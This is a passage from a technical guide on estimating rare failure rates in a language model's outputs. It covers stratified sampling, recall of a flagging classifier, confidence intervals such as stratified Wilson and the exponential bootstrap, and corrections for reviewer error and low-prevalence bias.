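Liu gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range for λ. If C has no failures, even λ = 0.5 raises the standard error by only 0.01 points. If C still fails at its old rate of 0.02%, λ = 0.5 gives a standard error very close to the smallest possible, 0.057. A team that has seen no failures in C can't tell which is true, so it has good reason to choose a value near the top of the range.

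### Rotating strata and clustering the remainder

Reviewing more outputs from C does little to reveal failures in the Icelandic group. With a minimum quota of 200, the sample would include an Icelandic output in about one week out of three, and only half of those outputs are failures. To find small groups, the team has to divide C in other ways.

The team could divide the outputs differently each week, such as by language in the first week, conversation length in the second, topic in the third and tool access in the fourth. Suppose Icelandic and nine other small languages each account for 2,000 outputs in the language week. The team could move 200 of C's 991 reviews to these languages, 20 to each. If outputs in all ten languages failed at C's usual rate, the standard error for that week would rise from 0.057 to 0.060 points. If half of the Icelandic outputs failed, the experts would find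 about ten failures in the 20 they reviewed.

With rotation, a fault in Icelandic could go unnoticed for up to three weeks while the team examines other features, and the smaller groups do not get a failure rate every week. The overall weekly estimates remain comparable because each week's weights match that week's strata. Rotation still covers only the features that the team thinks of.

Clustering can suggest groups that nobody thought of. An algorithm sorts C's outputs by similarity, and the team treats the clusters as strata. Suppose C splits into 45 clusters of 20,000 outputs each, all the Icelandic outputs fall into the same cluster, and about 5% of that cluster's outputs are failures. With 20 reviews per cluster, or 900 in total, the experts find about one Icelandic failure, no more than they would have found without the clusters.

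The benefit comes from following up in the same cluster, where another 100 reviews would find about five failures, whereas 100 reviews spread across C would usually find none. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues works the same way and also gives each group a short description that can help people recognise a pattern. The team should keep these extra reviews out of that week's estimate, because it chose where to do them after seeing the verdicts. The clusters may also change when the algorithm runs on new data, so the team can't easily track them from week to week. If the algorithm scatters the Icelandic outputs among many clusters by topic, the follow-up will find little.

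### Estimating how many failures the classifier misses

Reviews of unflagged outputs also show how much the classifier misses. Recall is the share of all failures that the classifier flags:

recall = flagged failures / (flagged failures + unflagged failures).

In the running example, the proportion is 2,000/3,080, or 65%. Reviewers can count flagged failures by reading stratum A, but they need samples from strata B and C for the unflagged ones.

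The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean recall together with precision, the share of removed content that broke the rules. Accuracy alone can mislead when violations are rare. They built a simple keyword filter and applied it to online comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. A filter that removed nothing would have been right about 94% of comments.

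To estimate recall, people label a sample of the content that the filter left visible. Wei and colleagues proposed stratifying this sample with a separate classifier, which in the best case halved the number of labels needed. They applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit forums and estimated that moderators had removed at most about 10% of the attacks in a politics forum and 84% in a legal advice forum. These are upper limits because the researchers had incomplete records of removed comments and counted every removal as correct.

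The choice of population also matters. Wei and colleagues note that a platform could report recall for all visible content or only for content that users had reported. The narrower figure would leave out violations that no user had reported.

Estimating recall takes many labels when failures are rare. Wei and colleagues calculate that random sampling needs about 96,000 labels to estimate a violation rate of 0.1% to within 20%, with 95% confidence. The unflagged outputs in the running example fail at almost exactly that rate. The Neyman quotas give a more precise estimate than random sampling would with the same number of labels, but one week's estimate of unflagged failures is still about 1,080 with a standard error of 530. Moving that estimate by one standard error in either direction gives a recall between 55% and 78%. The estimate becomes more useful when the team averages several weeks.

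If C receives no reviews, the team will calculate recall from A and B alone and get about 69%, however many failures C contains. With 4,500 failures in C, true recall would be 27%.

### Auditing the cases that nobody reviews

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in medicine. Conformal triage uses a model's risk score to release a patient without review, flag the patient as urgent or defer the case to ordinary review. It uses labelled cases to set its thresholds so that the set of possible outcomes it predicts includes the true one for a chosen share of patients, here 90%.

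The audit used 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. Li and colleagues repeatedly divided them into three groups, using one to adjust the scores to the death rate, another to set the thresholds and the third to see which patients the system released. This way, no patient's outcome helped both to set a rule and to test it.

For one model, adjusting the scores reduced the share of patients sent for review from 100% to 42.5%. Coverage still appeared to meet the 90% target, falling only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system released 39% of the patients who later died.

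The overall target allows this because deaths are a minority. If 22.8% of patients die and the system may be wrong about 10% of all patients, those errors could include 44% of the deaths (10/22.8). For events rarer than 10%, the target gives no protection. In the running example, failures make up 0.308% of outputs, so a system could miss every failure and still be right about more than 99% of outputs.

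Setting a separate threshold for patients who died reduced the share of deaths released to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of patients to review. The method needs at least nine labelled deaths to set that threshold for a 90% target, and the group used to set it contained only about seven on average. A review team would need about 2,900 simple random reviews to collect nine failures. For a 99% target, it would need 99 failures, or about 32,000 reviews.

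The study covers a single group of past patients, and its repeated splits of the data reuse the same 28 deaths. The adjustment made almost no difference for a second model, and the system released about 41% of the deaths with or without it. The percentages may therefore not apply in other settings, especially to language models, but the method of checking does. A team that lets a classifier release outputs unread can sample the released outputs and report what share of all failures they contain, alongside the number of reviews saved.

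## Confidence intervals and reviewer error when failures are rare

A team usually reports an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This is called the normal interval, after the normal distribution. A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true value across many samples. For a 95% interval, coverage should be 95%.

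When failures are rare, the coverage of the normal interval is too low because the team has to estimate each stratum's variance from the verdicts. In the 82% of weeks when reviewers find no failures in C, that stratum adds nothing to the calculated variance, although it accounts for half of the true variance. The standard error is then about 0.041 percentage points instead of 0.057, or 29% too small. With 62 failures in A, 7 in B and none in C, the interval runs from 0.21% to 0.37%.

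When reviewers do find a failure in C, it counts as 908 failures, five times C's true total, and the interval widens to between 0.18% and 0.57%. Finding one more failure has reduced the lower limit, which makes no sense.

In the running example, the normal interval contains the true rate of 0.308% in about 91% of weeks, and nearly all the intervals that miss are too low. Coverage falls if C's failure rate is higher than the team believes. If 0.1% of C's outputs failed, the interval would miss the true rate in about 22% of all weeks and in three out of five weeks with no failures found in C.

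### YouTube's simulations and the stratified Wilson interval

Liu shows the same problem in simulations based on YouTube's sampling. In an example with 1,000 reviews, when the sample contained no violations from the low-risk group, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small. With 10,000 reviews, the expected number of violations from that group was 6.7, but about a third of samples had five or fewer, which made the standard error at least 9% too small. Sampling by risk makes this worse because it takes reviews away from the low-risk group, where violations are already scarce.

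A second test used artificial data with five strata and 4,000 simulations. The normal interval performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 reviews, which would take the team in the running example 50 weeks.

A common remedy is to add a few imaginary verdicts to the real ones. The Agresti–Coull interval adds two failures and two passes, and the Jeffreys interval adds half a failure and half a pass. These additions matter in a large, safe stratum such as C, where half a failure represents about 450 failures in the population and two represent about 1,800, more than half of the true total. Liu found that Jeffreys intervals covered the true rate too rarely in small samples, usually because the whole interval lay above it.

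The stratified Wilson interval, which Xin Yan and Xiao Gang Su published in 2010, did better. The ordinary Wilson interval, for a single group, contains every rate p that would put the observed rate within z standard errors of it. The standard error comes from p itself, so it does not shrink to zero when the sample contains no failures. For x failures in n reviews, the limits are

(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

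With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²).

To combine strata, the team could calculate 95% limits for each one and average them by stratum share. The result would be too wide, because it would allow for every stratum being wrong in the same direction at once. The method therefore uses a smaller multiplier,

z′ = 1.96 × √(Σ W_h² v_h) / Σ W_h √v_h,

where v_h is the estimated variance of the failure rate in stratum h. The team calculates Wilson limits in each stratum with z′ in place of z, multiplies them by the stratum shares and adds them up.

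In the week with no failures in C, z′ is 1.41, which amounts to adding about one failure and one pass to each stratum. C's limits are 0 and 0.20%, and the interval for the whole population runs from 0.22% to 0.57%. This interval is wider than the normal interval, almost entirely at the top, because undiscovered failures in C can only raise the true rate.

In Liu's simulations, this interval's coverage was slightly above 95%. With about 25,000 reviews, the intervals that missed the true value were too high roughly as often as they were too low. Liu recommends this method for YouTube's videos but says that no method is best for every problem.

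### Waymo's exponential bootstrap

Chen, Zhou and colleagues at Waymo developed a method that also works when every item has its own sampling weight (*Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, 2026). Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, wants to know how often a new version of its software would cause events such as traffic congestion. It samples stretches of recorded driving, simulates them with the new software, and has people review a sample of the suspicious events. Both samples favour likely problems, so a confirmed event's weight depends on its chance of selection at both stages.

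Their method, the exponential bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Multiply the weight of each confirmed failure by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and add up the results.
2. Multiply one further weight, the "next weight", by another such random number, and add it to the total from step 1.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of the totals from step 1, and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of the totals from step 2.

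The next weight represents a failure that the sample could easily have included but didn't. It keeps the upper limit above zero even when reviewers find no failures. In theory it should be the largest possible weight, but when selection probabilities vary continuously, that weight can be so large that the interval is too wide to be useful. Chen and colleagues instead use the largest observed weight or an estimate of the typical weight, whichever is greater. A team with three strata can use the largest of its three weights, 908.

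| Method | 95% interval, no failures found in C | 95% interval, one failure found in C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.21–0.37% | 0.18–0.57% |
| Stratified Wilson | 0.22–0.57% | 0.25–0.69% |
| Exponential bootstrap | 0.22–0.63% | 0.25–0.80% |

Chen and colleagues argue that adding a new type of event should always raise both confidence limits, a property they call monotonicity. In their example, they add one event with a weight of 100 to 100 events with a weight of 1. With the gamma interval, an established method, the lower limit then falls from 84 to 68. A team using this method could report that medical failures alone number at least 84 per million outputs, but that failures of all kinds may number only 68. With a weighted version that Chen and colleagues derived, the lower limit rises to 103.

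The same thing happened with Waymo's data. Reviewers had confirmed 38 events with small weights in one category and a single event with a large weight in another. At the 90% level, in rescaled units, adding the second category lowered the gamma method's lower limit from 148 to 141 but raised the exponential bootstrap's lower limit from 149 to 226. It also raised the bootstrap's upper limit from 472 to 2,060, which shows how much uncertainty one heavily weighted event can add.

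In simulations, Chen and colleagues compared their exponential bootstrap with the Poisson bootstrap, which uses random whole-number counts and no next weight. When reviewers find no failures, the Poisson bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero, so its intervals missed the true rate almost every time as the review budget approached zero. The exponential bootstrap generally achieved its stated coverage. It did badly when sampling favoured risky cases much more strongly than the square-root rule does and the next weight was estimated by assuming that rule, with its 90% intervals missing the true rate more than 35% of the time at some small budgets.

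### The effect of wrong verdicts

All of these intervals assume that every verdict is correct. Let r be the share of true failures that reviewers recognise, f the share of acceptable outputs that they wrongly mark as failures, and θ the true failure rate. Then

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

When failures are rare, f matters far more than r, because almost all outputs are acceptable and reviewers could wrongly mark any of them as a failure. Dobi and colleagues give an example for Pinterest in which both θ and f are 0.1%, so about half of all recorded failures are false. Even if reviewers also miss a tenth of the true failures, the measured rate is still 90% above the true rate.

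Experts may find it hard to keep f as low as 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues compared single verdicts by trained but non-expert reviewers with the majority verdict of three. The majority vote lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another, so single reviewers must have wrongly marked at least those percentages of the acceptable items. Those test sets may have contained more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does, but even an f of 1% would raise the running example's measured rate from 0.308% to about 1.3%.

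If f is the same everywhere, stratification doesn't change the average bias, but it concentrates that bias in very few verdicts. With f at 0.1%, the 991 reviews of C produce about one false failure and 0.2 true ones a week, so five in six of the failures recorded there are false. Each false failure in C raises the estimate by 0.09 percentage points, nearly a third of the true rate, compared with 0.003 points for a false failure in A.

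If the team knows r and f, it can reverse the calculation:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. It is exact if the true error rates are known, but the team has to estimate them too, and f is the harder one to estimate precisely enough. If f is 0.1%, estimating it with a standard error of 0.057 points, the same as the sampling error of the weekly estimate, would take about 3,000 acceptable outputs with both an ordinary verdict and a reliable one. That is more than the team's weekly budget. This is why Dobi and colleagues size their validation samples by the number of acceptable items. The correction also gives C a negative failure rate in a week with no recorded failures there, and replacing that rate with zero would bias the average upwards.

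*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more stable correction for automatic judges. The method estimates θ, r and f together and restricts r and f to ranges that are plausible given the labelled data. This introduces some bias but reduces variation. A version with separate error rates in each stratum reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The method would do little to improve the estimate of r in stratum C. If the labelled data contain no failures from C, its plausible range for r there is 12.5% to 87.5%.

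Pinterest normally publishes its uncorrected rate and applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or about 0.03% in the running example. Dobi and colleagues draw the validation sample with the same selection probabilities as the main sample, because errors may be more common among risky or widely viewed items. If they are, error rates from a convenient set of examples would give the wrong correction.

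### Second reviews

The protection that takes the fewest extra reviews is to have additional experts check the recorded failures with the largest sampling weights. The team can expect only about one recorded failure a week in C, so getting two extra opinions on each would add about two reviews a week. Similarly, when Pinterest's measured rate rises unexpectedly, experts recheck the violations that most influence the estimate before the company accepts that the change is real.

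However, checking only recorded failures removes false failures without recovering the ones that reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of real failures (r) and wrongly fail 0.1% of acceptable outputs (f). The two errors partly cancel, and the measured rate averages 0.346%, which is 12% too high. If perfect second reviewers then remove every false failure, the verdicts become more accurate, but the average falls to 0.246%, which is 20% too low.

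To avoid this, the team should also recheck a random sample of passes. With r at 80%, stratum A would contain about 262 recorded passes, including 12 missed failures. Rereading 50 passes would find two or three of these failures. Each one found represents about 168 outputs (the original sampling weight of 32 multiplied by 262/50), which the team can add to the estimate.

This works much less well in C, where reviewers with the same r would miss one sampled failure about every 25 weeks. The team would have to assume that reviewers recognise about the same share of failures in C as in A. That is doubtful if the failures in C are unfamiliar, or if reviewers become less attentive when they rarely see one.

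### How the share of failures affects reviewers' standards

Psychologists have studied this kind of inattention mostly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect. Screening mammograms contain about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. That rate is close to the failure rate in the running example.

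In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity, how well people can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, how much evidence people want before they report a target. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence, with an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). The researchers found no reliable change in sensitivity and no clear difference between professionals and novices.

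The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger effects, which suggests selective publication. Caruso and colleagues were able to include fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2 to 5% of trials, and few had targets in under 1%, so there is little evidence for strata as safe as C.

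Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. They also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical requests became rare. The shift persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found a similar but small effect in judgments about symptoms, a task closer to reviewing text than classifying dots is.

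Feedback appears to explain much of the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) used a classification task like Levari's. By Caruso and colleagues' account, people told after each trial whether they were right became stricter about what counted as a target, while people without feedback became more lenient. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift towards missing targets in studies that gave feedback after every trial. However, removing feedback does not always reverse the shift. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells. Both groups reported fewer targets when targets were rare and they received feedback, but neither group's standard changed significantly without it.

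Expert reviewers of model outputs rarely learn the correct answer after each verdict. On this evidence, their standard for failure in a stratum with few failures could stay the same or widen to include borderline outputs. Widening would distort the estimated failure rate more than missing failures would. If reviewers missed every failure in C, the estimate would fall by 0.018 percentage points on average, but if they wrongly marked an extra 0.1% of C's acceptable outputs as failures, it would rise by 0.09 points. Missing failures is worse when the goal is to find new kinds of failure. None of these experiments tested experts on long written answers, so the size of either effect in such reviews is unknown.

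The quotas also affect how often reviewers see failures. Raising A's quota from 312 to 1,000 increases the share of failures among the outputs they read from about 3.5% to 10%. Any effect on reviewers' standards would look like a change in the system. If the share of missed failures rose from 7% to 30%, as in Wolfe's experiment, the measured rate would fall by about a quarter even if nothing else had changed. The team should therefore keep the mix of outputs fairly stable across the weeks it wants to compare. After a large change in quotas, it can ask reviewers to judge some older outputs again, mixed in with the new ones, to see whether their verdicts have changed.

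Adding known failures to keep reviewers alert has mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce missed targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts with many targets and with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. In C, one more false alarm could easily add more error to the estimate than better detection would remove. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read every image. Known failures can still help the team measure r, if it excludes them from the estimated failure rate.

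### Hiding the stratum from reviewers

Reviewers who know which stratum an output comes from expect failures in A and passes in C, so they may judge the same borderline answer differently in the two strata. The team would then overestimate the difference between the strata and use that overestimate to set next week's quotas. It would also be wrong to use reviewer error rates measured in A to correct the estimate for C.

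The team can reduce this risk by removing flags and risk scores from the review screen and mixing the strata in random order. Each reviewer should also receive outputs from every stratum they are qualified to judge. If one group of reviewers read only stratum A and another only stratum C, a difference between the groups would look like a difference between the strata.

The stratum can't always be hidden from reviewers. They can see that a question is about medicine, and outputs in B may need specialist reviewers. Very harmful outputs may also need attention before the rest of the sample. The team can send those to an urgent queue for action and still have someone else, who doesn't see the label, judge them as part of the sample.

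Second reviewers should not know the first verdict. If only recorded failures get a second review, they can infer it. Mixing in a random sample of outputs that the first reviewers passed hides the verdict, and the team also needs that sample to estimate how many failures the first reviewers missed.
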